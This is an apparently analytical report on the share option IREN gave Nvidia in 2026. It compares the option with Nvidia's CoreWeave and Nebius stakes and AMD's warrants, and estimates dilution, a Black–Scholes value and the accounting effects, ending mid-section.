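Supporters can point to the rise in IREN's shares after the announcement as evidence that investors approved. The shares had closed at $56.85 on 7 May, down 6.77%, before the news came out. According to FX Leaders, they jumped as much as 27% in after-hours trading, to about $72, then fell back to end near $60.80, up 7%. They were still near $61 the next day, when 24/7 Wall St.'s *IREN Jumps 7% on $3.4 Billion NVIDIA AI Cloud Deal* (2026) put IREN's market value at about $20.8 billion.

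A 7% rise added roughly $1.4 billion to that value, but only returned the shares to about their 6 May close. They had also gained 38% in a week, so some investors may have bought expecting good news.

It is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the option, because IREN also announced the cloud contract, the 5-gigawatt partnership, the purchase of a Spanish data centre developer, and a fall in quarterly revenue from $184.7 million to $144.8 million on the same day. 24/7 Wall St. named the cloud contract as the main cause of the rise. This is plausible because the option alone should have lowered the share price slightly. IREN's shareholders had given Nvidia something valuable for little or no cash, and could benefit only if Nvidia's involvement brought them something else.

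The shares fell back within days, when IREN announced its convertible notes. TokenPost reported that market watchers called the fall an "overreaction", although the deal had also drawn attention to how IREN would pay for its expansion. The fall is weak evidence about the option too, because many buyers of convertible notes protect themselves by borrowing the company's shares and selling them (short selling), which pushes the price down even when those buyers have no complaint about the business.

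The much larger fall since then counts against the more enthusiastic claims of May, because neither Nvidia's endorsement nor the $70 exercise price kept IREN's shares from falling. It does not prove the sceptics right, however, since other companies' shares fell too. According to Parekh, IREN, CoreWeave and Nebius shares all fell by 15 to 20% in one week of October, and Nvidia had bought shares in the other two.

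### Where the disagreement turns on facts

Supporters and sceptics will probably go on disagreeing about Nvidia's motives. Three of their disagreements depend on terms and numbers that can be checked:

- Supporters treat the option as comparable to Nvidia's investments in other neoclouds, while sceptics see a cheap substitute for one. This depends on what a company receives when Nvidia buys its shares outright, and when it receives it.
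- Supporters stress that Nvidia must pay more than the May share price, while sceptics stress that it will buy only when the shares are worth more than it pays. The cost to existing shareholders depends on how many shares IREN issues and how far above $70 they trade at the time.
- Supporters count the $2.1 billion as possible funding for new data centres. Its usefulness depends on how much IREN has to spend, and on whether the money could arrive before the bills do.

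## How the option compares with a direct equity stake

In the four months before the IREN deal, Nvidia invested about $2 billion in each of two other neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nebius. All three deals involve about $2 billion and a plan for roughly 5 gigawatts of data centres using Nvidia's chips. But CoreWeave and Nebius got their money upfront, while IREN has yet to receive any from the option.

### How Nvidia invested in CoreWeave and Nebius

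On 26 January 2026 CoreWeave (2026) announced that Nvidia had invested $2 billion in its Class A common stock at $87.20 a share. Davis Polk's *CoreWeave $2 billion equity raise and collaboration framework with NVIDIA* gives the number of shares as 22,935,780. CoreWeave announced no chip milestones or other conditions on the investment. Nvidia was already CoreWeave's third-largest shareholder, with a 6.3% stake, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia invests US$2 billion in CoreWeave, expands partnership* (2026).

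On 11 March Nvidia agreed to invest about $2 billion in Nebius through a "pre-funded warrant" on 21,065,936 shares, according to Nebius's *Form 6-K* (2026). The holder of a pre-funded warrant pays nearly the full price of the shares upfront and a token sum to collect them later. Nvidia paid about $94.94 a share upfront and would pay another hundredth of a cent a share, or about $2,107 in total, to collect them all. The warrant has no fixed expiry date, and Nvidia may exercise it at any time, subject to conditions that Nebius did not list. Nvidia also agreed not to sell the warrant or the shares for six months without Nebius's consent.

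Nvidia paid close to the market price for its stake in Nebius. Nebius shares rose 15% to $110.82 on the morning of the announcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in Nebius for New Data Center Deal* (2026), which implies a previous close of about $96.

The Nebius security and the IREN option are both warrants, but they divide the risk in opposite ways. The Nebius warrant is in effect a direct equity stake with delayed delivery of the shares, so if Nebius's shares halve, Nvidia loses about half of what it paid.

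### Nvidia's gain or loss under each structure

If Nvidia had invested $2.1 billion directly in new IREN shares at the 7 May close of $56.85, it would have received about 36.9 million shares. The table compares that purchase with the option at four share prices, assuming the option has fully vested and Nvidia exercises it for cash.

| IREN share price | Value of 36.9 million shares | Gain or loss on direct purchase | Gain or loss on option |
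|---|---|---|---|
| $14.48 | $0.53 billion | –$1.57 billion | 0 |
| $70 | $2.59 billion | +$0.49 billion | 0 |
| $100 | $3.69 billion | +$1.59 billion | +$0.90 billion |
| $140 | $5.17 billion | +$3.07 billion | +$2.10 billion |

The lowest price, which Sirois reported in early December, is close to the $14.05 in EconoTimes' *IREN Stock Gains About 9% to $14.05 Before Friday Trading* (2026), from late November.

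With IREN shares at $14.48, Nvidia would have lost about three-quarters of its money on a direct purchase. With the option, it can choose not to exercise, so it would lose only what it paid for the option, if anything.

Nvidia gives up part of the gain in return for this protection. Above $70 the direct purchase earns more, because the same $2.1 billion buys 36.9 million shares instead of 30 million. The difference is the value of the extra 6.9 million shares, which is $0.69 billion at a share price of $100 and $0.97 billion at $140. The option is better for Nvidia only if the shares end below $56.85.

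That comparison leaves out interest, which favours the option. Nvidia keeps its $2.1 billion until it exercises, and at 4% a year the money would earn about $455 million over five years. Counting that interest, buying shares in May 2026 would beat the option only if IREN's share price rose by more than a fifth in five years, to above about $69.

The table also assumes full vesting, although IREN had probably deployed only about 7% of the required GPUs by November. If half the option had vested when the shares reached $100, Nvidia's gain would be $450 million, whereas its gain on shares bought outright wouldn't depend on how many GPUs IREN deployed. The table further assumes that IREN's share price would be the same under both structures. With $2.1 billion more in cash from a direct sale, IREN would have had less need to borrow or sell other shares, and its price might have held up somewhat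 better.

### When IREN gets the money

A direct sale to Nvidia in May would have added $2.1 billion to IREN's cash, which was $2.6 billion at the end of April, according to the call transcript in MarketBeat's *IREN Q3 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). The other shareholders would have benefited too, because IREN would have sold shares for $56.85 that are now worth $14.48. To raise $2.1 billion at the current price, IREN would have to sell 145 million shares, almost four times as many as it would have sold to Nvidia.

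Nvidia has a financial reason to exercise the option only when IREN's shares are above $70, and at that price IREN could sell new shares to other investors for at least as much. The option is therefore most likely to bring in money when IREN can most easily raise it elsewhere, and it brings in none when the shares are weak and new money is expensive.

The money would also come late in each project. IREN's chief financial officer, Anthony Lewis, told analysts in May that the company pays for a site's early development from its own cash and from money raised at company level. Project loans become possible later, once construction and customer contracts are under way. Cash from a direct stake is available from the first stage, whereas the option vests only after IREN has paid for the building and installed the GPUs. Exercise money could repay some of that spending or go towards the next site,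 but IREN has to fund the initial work from other sources.

This delay also makes the $70 price much less attractive. Supporters point out that it is 23% above IREN's share price of $56.85 on the day of the deal. If Nvidia waits until May 2031, that premium works out at about 4.25% a year, which is less than IREN pays on its GPU loans. In August IREN reported one loan at 6.0% and another at 9.0%. A payment of $70 in May 2031 is worth about $52 in May 2026 at 6%, and about $45 at 9%. By this measure, $56.85 in cash would have been worth more to IREN than a guaranteed $70 five years later, and Nvidia's payment is not guaranteed.

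Earlier exercise would increase the present value of Nvidia's payment to IREN. If Nvidia paid the $70 per share after two years, the payment would have a present value of about $62 per share at a 6% discount rate. But Nvidia has good reasons to wait, like any holder of such an option on shares that pay no dividend.

### Votes, dividends and influence

An option holder normally has no votes and receives no dividends until it exercises the option. The companies announced no exception for Nvidia. IREN pays no dividends, so for now the practical difference is voting rights.

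With 36.9 million shares, Nvidia would have owned roughly a tenth of IREN's ordinary shares in May and could have voted on directors and takeovers. It would not have controlled the company, but the board and other shareholders would have had a reason to consult it. At Nebius, Nvidia can get votes whenever it likes by exercising its warrant for about $2,107 in total, provided it meets the warrant's conditions. To get votes at IREN, it would have to pay $70 a share, and it could buy only shares that had vested.

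Nvidia hardly depends on shareholder votes for influence over IREN, because it supplies IREN's GPUs, rents computing from it and is helping to design its next data centres. A shareholder with a tenth of the company would struggle to have as much influence.

### What each structure offers lenders

Selling new shares for cash protects a company's lenders, because shareholders' money absorbs losses first. If IREN had sold Nvidia $2.1 billion of shares and later run into trouble, it would have had that much more cash, or equipment bought with it, to set against its debts, and Nvidia would have had no right to demand its money back. The option gives lenders no such protection until Nvidia exercises it.

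IREN's own loans suggest that lenders look mainly at who is renting the GPUs. The 6.0% loan, of $3.6 billion, pays for GPUs serving Microsoft. The 9.0% loan, of $2.4 billion, pays for GPUs at Mackenzie in British Columbia, and IREN groups it with loans for customers that lack investment-grade credit ratings. IREN described the Mackenzie loan as new in August, three months after it gave Nvidia the option. Even with the option in place, the Mackenzie rate is three percentage points higher than the Microsoft rate, which adds about $72 million to IREN's annual interest.

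The loans may differ in other ways that affect the rate, and IREN might have paid even more without Nvidia's backing. But if the option reassured lenders much, the effect should have been clearest on a loan where the customers' credit was weak.

A direct investment would not necessarily have brought the rate down to 6% either. As part of their agreement, CoreWeave and Nvidia said they intended to use Nvidia's "financial strength" to help CoreWeave obtain land, power and buildings more quickly. That may matter more to CoreWeave's creditors than the shares do. The companies gave no amount, and an intention is not a guarantee, but it suggests Nvidia would back some of CoreWeave's obligations. Roberts told analysts only that IREN and Nvidia were discussing other forms of support.

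### AMD's warrants for OpenAI and Meta

The IREN option's vesting rule has a closer precedent in AMD's deal with OpenAI. The warrant of 5 October 2025 lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. In its regulatory filing, AMD set out several conditions:

- The first part vests after AMD has delivered 1 gigawatt of its MI450 GPUs. The whole warrant vests only if OpenAI, or other companies buying for it, purchase 6 gigawatts.
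- AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, ending at $600 for the last part.
- OpenAI must meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can exercise the parts that have vested.
- The warrant expires on 5 October 2030.

OpenAI also made a binding commitment to buy the first gigawatt.

AMD will raise almost no money from its warrant with OpenAI. If OpenAI buys all 160 million shares, it will pay $1.6 million for them, and at $600 each they would be worth $96 billion. They equal about a tenth of the 1.62 billion shares that AMD had outstanding at the time, according to RTÉ. The warrant works as a discount on AMD's chips in the form of AMD shares. In the contract, AMD calls it "a material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the supply agreement.

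In February 2026 AMD gave Meta a warrant on almost the same terms, again for 160 million shares at one cent. It vests fully at 6 gigawatts and has a final share-price target of $600. Meta also committed to buying the first gigawatt. Since Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, AMD was probably competing for its business rather than helping it afford the chips.

The AMD warrants reward a customer, while the IREN option rewards a supplier, so the warrants are not a precedent for giving a supplier the right to buy shares. They do show that chip companies had already used deployment or purchase milestones to decide how many shares a partner could have. Once the milestones are met, AMD's customer pays almost nothing for its shares, whereas Nvidia would have to pay IREN $70 a share, which was above the market price when the companies made the deal.

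OpenAI and Nvidia also gain differently from a rising share price. The last part of OpenAI's AMD warrant can vest only if AMD's shares reach $600, when each share in it would be worth almost the full $600. Nvidia's gain on its IREN option grows gradually, from $1 a share when IREN trades at $71 to $30 a share at $100.

AMD published its whole contract with OpenAI, which shows how a similar agreement handles some questions that IREN's announcements leave open. OpenAI generally can't transfer the warrant outside its own group. If AMD ends the supply agreement because OpenAI breached it, the unvested shares are cancelled. AMD must also wait for any antitrust clearance before it issues shares.

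The contract also allows cashless exercise, which makes almost no difference to AMD because the exercise price is one cent a share. With the shares at $600, OpenAI would give up fewer than 3,000 of its 160 million shares instead of paying cash. The same clause would matter much more to IREN, whose agreement sets the exercise price at $70.

The main terms of the four agreements are:

| Agreement | What the investor received | Paid upfront | Price per share | Main conditions announced |
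|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and CoreWeave, January 2026 | 22.9 million shares | $2 billion | $87.20 | None |
| Nvidia and Nebius, March 2026 | Pre-funded warrant on 21.1 million shares | About $2 billion | About $94.94 | No sale for six months |
| Nvidia and IREN, May 2026 | Option on 30 million shares | No payment announced | $70 | 600,000 GPUs deployed for full vesting; regulatory conditions |
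| OpenAI and AMD, October 2025 | Warrant on 160 million shares | No payment announced | $0.01 | 6 gigawatts purchased and AMD shares at $600 for full vesting |

### Why Nvidia may have chosen an option

Nvidia and IREN gave no reason in their joint release for using an option instead of a direct purchase. Roberts said on the call that the structure ties Nvidia's capital to IREN's progress, but he was speaking for IREN. Nvidia's reasons have to be inferred from its actions in this deal and elsewhere.

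The simplest inference is that Nvidia wanted to limit its risk. BTW Media reads the structure this way, and the payoffs are consistent with that reading. IREN was also less proven than a large investor might like. Its AI cloud brought in only $33.6 million in the quarter before the deal, and IREN had not yet handed over its first liquid-cooled hall to Microsoft. An option let Nvidia see whether IREN could build at scale before buying shares.

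The wording of the announcements offers weak support. CoreWeave's release said that Nvidia's investment reflected its "confidence" in CoreWeave's business, and Nebius's release used almost the same phrase. IREN's release has no equivalent sentence, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised the company in it. But companies often reuse such phrases in press releases, and a sentence about an investment would have been odd in IREN's release because Nvidia had not yet made one.

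The option may not reflect a judgement on IREN in particular. In the same week, Nvidia obtained its right to invest in Corning, a long-established glassmaker that has little in common with IREN, a former Bitcoin miner. Nvidia paid upfront in January and March, but by May it may have come to prefer such rights in general.

Saving cash and avoiding regulatory delay are less convincing explanations for the option. The shares would cost $2.1 billion, which is 7% of the $30 billion Nvidia had invested in OpenAI in February. A regulatory review might have delayed a direct purchase, but Nvidia could have paid IREN at once for a pre-funded warrant, as in the Nebius deal, and collected the voting shares after any review.

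IREN may also have preferred an option to a direct stake. It had $2.6 billion in cash, and Roberts told analysts that "capital markets are open" and had supported the company's plans. Its shares had risen 38% in a week. Management might well have thought $56.85 too low a price for a tenth of the company and preferred to wait for $70. The convertible notes IREN priced five days later fit this explanation, since they raised cash without selling shares at the May price.

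Nvidia may have asked for the option in return for the cloud contract, much as OpenAI and Meta received AMD shares for their orders. Davis Polk's notice on the IREN deal links the option to that contract. If Nvidia did ask for it on those terms, IREN did not give up an upfront $2.1 billion investment by agreeing to the option.

These explanations are compatible. Nvidia may have wanted protection against a fall while IREN wanted a higher price, and in May an option at $70 offered both. At December's share price, IREN would have done far better to sell the shares outright, but the announcements do not show whether Nvidia offered to buy them.

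## What the option costs IREN's shareholders

If Nvidia bought all 30 million shares, it would own about 6.6% of IREN. The other shareholders would lose less than 6.6% of the value of their holdings, because Nvidia would pay $2.1 billion for its stake. Their loss would be only the difference between what the shares are worth and what Nvidia pays for them. They would lose nothing at share prices up to $70, and about 2% of the value of their holdings at $100.

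The option also had a cost on the day IREN granted it. Another investor would probably have paid several hundred million dollars for the same right, but the companies announced no payment from Nvidia.

### Dilution by number of shares

The percentage depends on how many shares IREN already has, and that number has risen quickly. Google Finance listed 357.4 million at the end of May and 394.1 million some time after IREN published its annual results on 27 August. The count had reached 424.4 million by 8 November, according to InTickers' *IREN Limited (IREN) Stock Analysis*. *IREN (NASDAQ:IREN) Posts Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Estimates By $0.06 EPS* (Jones, 2026) reported a loss of $263 million, or $0.66 a share, for the September quarter. That implies an average of about 398 million shares that quarter, which fits the trend.

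If Nvidia exercised the option in full, the 30 million new shares would make up 6.6% of the enlarged company based on the November share count, 7.0% based on the September quarter's average, and 7.7% based on the May count. Someone who owns 1% of IREN now would then own 0.93%.

The option covers a smaller percentage of IREN's shares than it did in May only because IREN has issued other shares. The share count rose by 67 million between late May and early November, more than twice the 30 million Nvidia can buy under the option. The 2.2 million option shares that had probably vested by November would add only 0.5% to the share count.

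### Dilution by value

Accountants measure the effect of options on earnings per share with the treasury-stock method. It assumes that the company spends the exercise money on buying back its own shares at the market price. If IREN's shares stood at $100, Nvidia's $2.1 billion would buy back 21 million of them, so the issue of 30 million would leave a net increase of 9 million. In general:

Net new shares = 30 million × (1 − 70 ÷ share price)

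The method gives zero at share prices of $70 or less, because Nvidia would have no reason to exercise the option. The table shows the results at higher prices, based on the November share count and the assumption that the option has fully vested.

| IREN share price | Net new shares | Nvidia's gain | Loss to other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $80 | 3.75 million | $0.3 billion | 0.9% |
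| $100 | 9 million | $0.9 billion | 2.1% |
| $140 | 15 million | $2.1 billion | 3.4% |
| $200 | 19.5 million | $3.9 billion | 4.4% |

The last column shows how much less the other shareholders' stakes are worth than if Nvidia had no option. At a share price of $100, for example, each share would have been worth $102.12 without the option. The loss grows with the share price but can never exceed 6.6%.

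Some analysts have forecast prices at which the option would cost shareholders money. Jones lists a target of $100 from Bernstein, set in August, and one of $85 from Compass Point. But B. Riley cut its target from $91 to $64 in late October, and a week later Cantor Fitzgerald, which had repeated its favourable rating after the Nvidia deal, cut its own from $99 to $47. If the shares reached Bernstein's target, someone who bought at December's $14.48 would have made almost seven times their money, and about 2% more without Nvidia's option.

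IREN's reported loss per share reflects none of this. Accounting rules exclude options from the calculation while a company is losing money, because counting more shares would make the loss per share look smaller.

### Why the option had a cost from the first day

The option costs IREN's shareholders something even while the shares are below $70, where Nvidia would lose money by exercising it. Suppose the shares had an even chance of ending the five years at $20 or at $120. The right to buy a share at $70 would then be worth either nothing or $50, and an investor might pay around $25 for it today, which IREN gave up by giving the right away.

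IREN has already paid heavily to retire similar rights. In December 2025 it bought back part of its older convertible notes, which lenders could exchange for shares at prices far below the market price. According to Davis Polk's *IREN $1.6 billion ordinary shares and $2.3 billion convertible notes offerings*, IREN planned to buy back notes with a principal of about $544 million. IREN's cash-flow statement shows that it paid $1,623.5 million, about three times as much. To help pay for this, it sold $1.6 billion of new shares at the same time. When a company issues convertible notes, the conversion price is normally above the share price, just as the $70 price of Nvidia's option was in May.

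### What the option was worth in May

The standard tool for valuing an option is the Black–Scholes formula, which economists published in 1973:

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S ÷ K) + (r + σ² ÷ 2) × T] ÷ (σ × √T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ × √T

C is the value of the right to buy one share. The other terms, with their values on 7 May, are:

- S, the share price: $56.85
- K, the exercise price: $70
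- T, the years until the option expires: 5
- r, the yearly interest rate on safe investments: about 4%
- σ, the volatility, which measures how widely the share's yearly returns vary: 90% in this first calculation
- N, the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below the number in brackets.

With these inputs, d₁ is 1.002 and d₂ is −1.010, so N(d₁) is 0.842 and N(d₂) is 0.156. The first term of the formula is $47.86. The second term, the discounted exercise price multiplied by the model's probability that Nvidia will exercise, is $8.95. The difference is the formula's value for the option, $38.91 a share or $1.17 billion for all 30 million shares.

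Volatility is the hardest input to choose, because the formula needs the volatility of the next five years. The result changes a good deal with it:

| Volatility | Value per share | Value if all 30 million vest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $24.0 | $0.72 billion |
| 60% | $28.2 | $0.85 billion |
| 70% | $32.1 | $0.96 billion |
| 90% | $38.9 | $1.17 billion |
| 110% | $44.4 | $1.33 billion |

IREN's recent share price record supports a high volatility figure. A volatility of 90% means typical daily moves of nearly 6%, and IREN's shares have had many larger ones. They rose 20% on 6 November and fell by up to 11% in a day ten days later, according to AktienCheck's *IREN Aktie* (2026). In the year to late May, they traded as low as $8.28 and as high as $76.87.

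Volatility of 90% is still hard to believe as a five-year forecast. At that level, IREN's shares would have only a 16% chance of ending above $70, but their average price in those cases would be about $374, more than six times the May price. Most of the $1.17 billion value comes from the few cases in which the share price rises extremely high.

A few days later, IREN bought options on its own shares, and their actual price is a better guide to the cost of Nvidia's option. It bought these "capped calls" from banks when it sold its new convertible notes. They pay IREN if its shares end above $73.07, which is the price at which lenders may convert and is close to Nvidia's $70 exercise price. The payment stops growing once the shares reach $110.30. IREN expected to pay $174.5 million for capped calls covering 35.6 million shares.

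Under Black–Scholes, these capped calls are worth about $169 million at 60% volatility but only $92 million at 90%. Higher volatility lowers their value because the share price is more likely to end far above the cap, where the payment has stopped growing, or far below $73. The price IREN paid therefore implies volatility of about 60%. This comparison is rough, because banks add a margin and use different volatilities for different exercise prices, but it is probably better evidence than the shares' recent swings.

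Assuming 60% volatility, the option was worth about $850 million, or roughly 4% of IREN's market value that day. Allowing for the new shares' effect on IREN's share price would lower that estimate by about 6%. Shareholders gained only if the option and the agreements announced with it brought IREN benefits worth more than that.

The vesting rule lowers the value further, because shares that never vest are worth nothing to Nvidia. If IREN stopped at 380,000 GPUs, its rough equivalent for the end of 2027, and shares vested in proportion to GPUs, Nvidia could buy 19 million shares and the $850 million would shrink to about $535 million. This probably overstates the reduction, because the option pays only if IREN's shares are above $70, and in most of those cases IREN will have built a lot of capacity. Slow vesting alone reduces the option's value only a little, since Nvidia has good reason to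 wait until 2031 to exercise it anyway.

The option IREN gave Nvidia in May therefore cost IREN's shareholders an estimated $500 million to $850 million. If Nvidia made an unannounced payment for it, the cost was lower by that amount.

### What the option is worth after the fall in IREN's shares

IREN's shares held up for about six weeks after the deal. They closed at $55.15 on 11 May, just before IREN priced the notes, and at $59.96 on 18 June. Jadeja (2026) then set a price target of $114.86 in *IREN Stock Set for 92% Surge*. At one point between IREN's August and November results, the shares traded at $40.50 to $42.18.

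IREN's shares fell most steeply in the autumn. On 5 November, the day IREN reported its September quarter, they closed at about $18. They recovered to $21.64 the next day, still far below their average of $36.25 over the previous 50 trading days. Sirois (2026) reported in *IREN Limited Plummets 67% in 6 Months* that the shares had dropped below $17 by 16 November, and that IREN had missed a milestone and needed another $6 billion. In early December they were at $14.48, down 61% since the start of the year.

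At that price and with about 4.4 years left, Black–Scholes values the option at $2.18 a share if volatility is 60%, or $65 million if all the shares vest. At 90% volatility, the value is $5.73 a share, or $172 million. At the November price of $21.64, the total would have been $150 million at 60% volatility and $311 million at 90%. So the option lost more than half its value at 60% volatility in about a month, and more than 90% between May and December.

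IREN's shareholders have not got that money back. If IREN had sold the option to an investor for $850 million in May, it would still have the cash, and the investor would hold a right worth about $65 million. Instead, the shareholders still have the same potential obligation to Nvidia, though it is now less likely to cost them anything because their shares have lost three-quarters of their value.

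For the option to pay off, the shares would have to rise by about 43% a year until May 2031. At either volatility, the formula gives a chance of between 4% and 5% that they end above $70. This probability is meant for pricing the option and assumes that the shares earn only the safe interest rate on average. Anyone who expects IREN to do better would put the chance higher. The shares have traded above $70 before, peaking at $76.87 in the autumn of 2025.

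### How the option may appear in IREN's accounts

If IREN gave Nvidia the option in return for the cloud contract, it would generally have to deduct the option's value from the contract's revenue as it earned that revenue. An exception applies if Nvidia supplies a separate product or service in return for the option and IREN can show what that product or service is worth.

If IREN valued the option at $850 million and deducted all of it from the cloud contract's revenue, it would report about $510 million of revenue a year from Nvidia instead of about $680 million. Nvidia would still pay the full amount in cash. IREN would fix the option's value as of the grant date, so the later fall in its share price would not reduce the deduction.

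IREN could also argue that it gave Nvidia the option for another purpose. If the option was in exchange for help with data-centre design and introductions to customers, its value would become an expense, or part of the cost of the assets that Nvidia helped to build. If it was a way of raising capital, IREN might record it within shareholders' equity, with no effect on revenue. If it counted as a liability, IREN would revalue it every quarter, and the fall in IREN's shares would have produced a paper profit.

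IREN probably did not record the option as a liability. Its balance sheet for 30 June has no line for derivative liabilities, and its "other liabilities" totalled about $62 million, far less than the option was worth then. IREN had not recorded the option as a prepaid discount at full value either, since its "other assets" totalled only $95 million. Little of the cost can have gone through expenses, because IREN's share-based pay for the whole quarter, including awards to employees, was $42.9 million.

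These figures are consistent with IREN deducting the option's value from its revenue under the Nvidia contract. IREN aims to start serving that contract in early 2027, so it had no revenue from it to reduce. The figures are also consistent with IREN recording the option within equity, which would leave no separate line in the summary accounts. Davis Polk linked the option to the cloud contract, which makes the deduction from revenue somewhat more likely.

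Investors could easily miss such a deduction, because the growth measure IREN promotes, "annualized run-rate revenue", leaves it out. IREN calculates this measure from contract prices. In the notes to its August results, it warned that the measure "excludes GAAP recognition and measurement effects" (GAAP is the American accounting standard) and that reported revenue may be materially lower. The revenue in its audited accounts is the figure to watch once the Nvidia contract starts.

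### Other sources of new shares

IREN has raised far more from other share sales and from convertible notes than it could receive from Nvidia's option. The table ranks the main sources by number of shares.

| Source | New shares | Price per share | Cash received by IREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares issued from late May to early November 2026 | 67 million | Mostly market prices | Yes |
| December 2025 convertible notes | 44.7 million | About $51 | $2.3 billion |
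| May 2026 convertible notes | 41.1 million | $73.07 | $3.0 billion |
| Nvidia's option | 30 million | $70 | None so far |
| Awards to staff and executives | Roughly 4 million a year | None or little | Very little |

The largest source of dilution is the only one whose shares have all been issued. Most of the 67 million shares probably came from IREN's at-the-market programme. In the June quarter alone, IREN raised $2,112 million by issuing ordinary shares, almost exactly what Nvidia would pay to exercise its option in full. If the average price was around $55, IREN issued about 38 million shares to raise that amount, compared with Nvidia's 30 million. Other investors therefore paid somewhat less per share than Nvidia's $70, but IREN did not have to wait for 600,000 GPUs to receive the money.

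Acquisitions probably account for some of the 67 million. IREN had completed its purchases of Mirantis and the Spanish developer Nostrum by late August. IREN's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), issued on 4 August, lets certain existing holders resell their shares to the public. Companies often file such documents for people who accepted shares as payment for a business, so these holders may include the sellers of Mirantis or Nostrum. After both purchases were complete, Google Finance listed 394.1 million shares, only 37 million more than in late May. The at-the-market programme could explain most of that increase, so the acquisitions probably added fewer shares than Nvidia's option could.

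#### The convertible notes

After IREN priced the May notes, the buyers used their right to buy another $400 million, which brought the total to $3 billion, according to Davis Polk's *IREN $3 billion convertible notes offering*. The notes could now convert into 41.1 million shares, up from 35.6 million on the original $2.6 billion.

The notes cover more shares than the option but would cost shareholders less at most share prices above $70, because IREN protected itself with the capped calls. If the shares were at $100 when the notes fell due, the lenders' conversion rights would be worth about $1.1 billion more than the money they lent, and the banks would owe IREN the same amount under the capped calls. IREN bought no such protection against Nvidia's option, which would cost shareholders $900 million at that price.

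Above a share price of $110.30, the banks' payments stop growing and the notes begin to dilute shareholders too. At $140, the notes' dilution, net of the banks' payments, would equal 8.7 million new shares by the treasury-stock method, compared with 15 million for the option. The notes would dilute shareholders more than the option only if the share price passed about $220.

Until IREN's shareholders approve buybacks under these contracts, or Australian law otherwise allows them, the banks will provide the protection in cash. If IREN settled the notes in shares during that time, it could issue all 41.1 million. Existing shareholders would then own a smaller percentage of the company, but the company would receive cash as compensation.

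Lenders can convert their notes freely only from September 2033, more than two years after Nvidia's option expires. Before then, they can convert only in certain circumstances. From June 2030, IREN may repay the notes early if its shares have traded above about $95 for long enough, which would push lenders to convert. The companies announced no similar right for IREN to make Nvidia exercise its option or give it up.

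The December 2025 notes would dilute shareholders at a lower share price than Nvidia's option, since their conversion price is about $51. IREN spent about $201 million on capped calls for those notes. It also raised roughly $1 billion from other convertible notes in the same financial year, which could add more shares.

If Nvidia exercised its whole option and lenders converted all of the December and May notes into shares, IREN would have about 540 million shares, and today's shareholders would own 79% of them. Nvidia's option would account for about a quarter of the new shares.

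#### Awards to staff and executives

IREN's share-based pay cost $205 million in the year to June, almost five times the previous year's $42.6 million. That equals about 4 million shares at around $50 each, or about 14 million at December's price. These conversions are rough because the expense depends on share prices when IREN made each award.

The awards include equity grants to the two chief executives. According to Quartr's *IREN (IREN) Proxy filing summary*, independent directors led the decision, the board approved the grants unanimously, and shareholders will get an advisory vote on executive pay. At roughly 4 million shares a year, the awards are small compared with the option's 30 million, but they would add up to about 20 million over the option's five-year life.

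#### Why a low share price matters more

The option is less of a threat to shareholders than IREN's need to sell shares at a low price. The option can hurt them only if the share price rises almost fivefold, to above $70, and even at $200 it would reduce the value of their holdings by less than 5%. To raise $1 billion at $14.48 a share, IREN would have to issue 69 million shares, which would give the new investors 14% of the company.

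## How much of IREN's construction the option could pay for

If Nvidia exercised the whole option, the $2.1 billion it paid would cover 7 to 8% of what IREN planned in August to spend in the year to June 2027. IREN has since cut that plan, which raises the share to just over 10%. Both percentages overstate how much the option could contribute, because IREN can't receive the full $2.1 billion until it has deployed 600,000 GPUs, which will take several years of spending.

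### What IREN plans to spend

In August IREN forecast capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and GPUs, of about $25 billion to $30 billion for the year. In *Q4 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the finance chief, Anthony Lewis, said this would complete the 2026 programme, equip the air-cooled halls due in 2027 and put up new liquid-cooled buildings at Childress and Sweetwater. The GPUs for those new buildings are in the following year's budget. At the density of the Microsoft halls, the buildings would hold about 114,000 GPUs, which would cost another $8 billion at $70,000 each.

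By November, IREN had cut its planned spending for the year to about $20 billion. It had spent about $5 billion in the September quarter and expected to spend about $15 billion more by June, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the November results call. Roberts blamed the cut on the state of the financial markets and told analysts that IREN would not pursue growth at any cost.

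IREN kept its capacity target for the end of 2027, and Roberts attributed the cut to slower investment in sites for later years. A reduction of $5 billion to $10 billion seems large for early development work alone. IREN may also have pushed some GPU purchases past June, since Roberts said the company was choosing not to buy all of next year's GPUs in advance.

### The cost of each GPU

In March IREN put the cost of its order for more than 50,000 B300 GPUs at about $3.5 billion, or about $70,000 per GPU, including servers, storage, networking and labour. Other orders cost a similar amount per GPU. MarketBeat (2025) reported GPU capex of about $5.8 billion for the Microsoft contract, or $76,000 for each of its 76,000 GPUs. The Dell systems for Nvidia's cloud contract cost about $1.6 billion, or roughly $65,000 per GPU if they contain about 25,000 GPUs.

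If the option vests evenly, each GPU that IREN deploys lets Nvidia buy $3,500 of shares at $70 each, which is 5% of the GPU's $70,000 price. Even if Nvidia bought the shares as soon as they vested, IREN would have to deploy 20 GPUs to receive enough money for one more.

Roberts told analysts in August that GPUs make up about two-thirds of a site's total cost, which implies about $105,000 per GPU, including its share of the building. At that rate, 600,000 GPUs and their buildings would cost about $63 billion.

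| Spending | Amount | Share that $2.1 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2027, August plan | $25–30 billion | 7–8% |
| Year to June 2027, November plan | About $20 billion | Just over 10% |
| Part of the November plan without funding | About $6 billion | 35% |
| 600,000 GPUs with their buildings | About $63 billion | 3% |

The last row is the fairest comparison because it sets the full payment against the full cost of earning it. A fair comparison for the current year would give a similar figure. If IREN had 150,000 GPUs in place by June 2027, Nvidia could have bought at most $525 million of shares, less than 3% of the year's spending.

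The option would probably pay for an even smaller share of construction, because its $70 exercise price is fixed while IREN's costs are rising. Lewis expected GPUs and data centres to cost 15 to 20% more for current and new projects. If a GPU cost $84,000, Nvidia's $3,500 would cover about 4% of it.

### Why the money comes after the bills

Nvidia's cloud contract shows the order in which IREN makes payments and might receive them. IREN's May filing on the Dell purchase gives the dates and payment terms for the GPUs.

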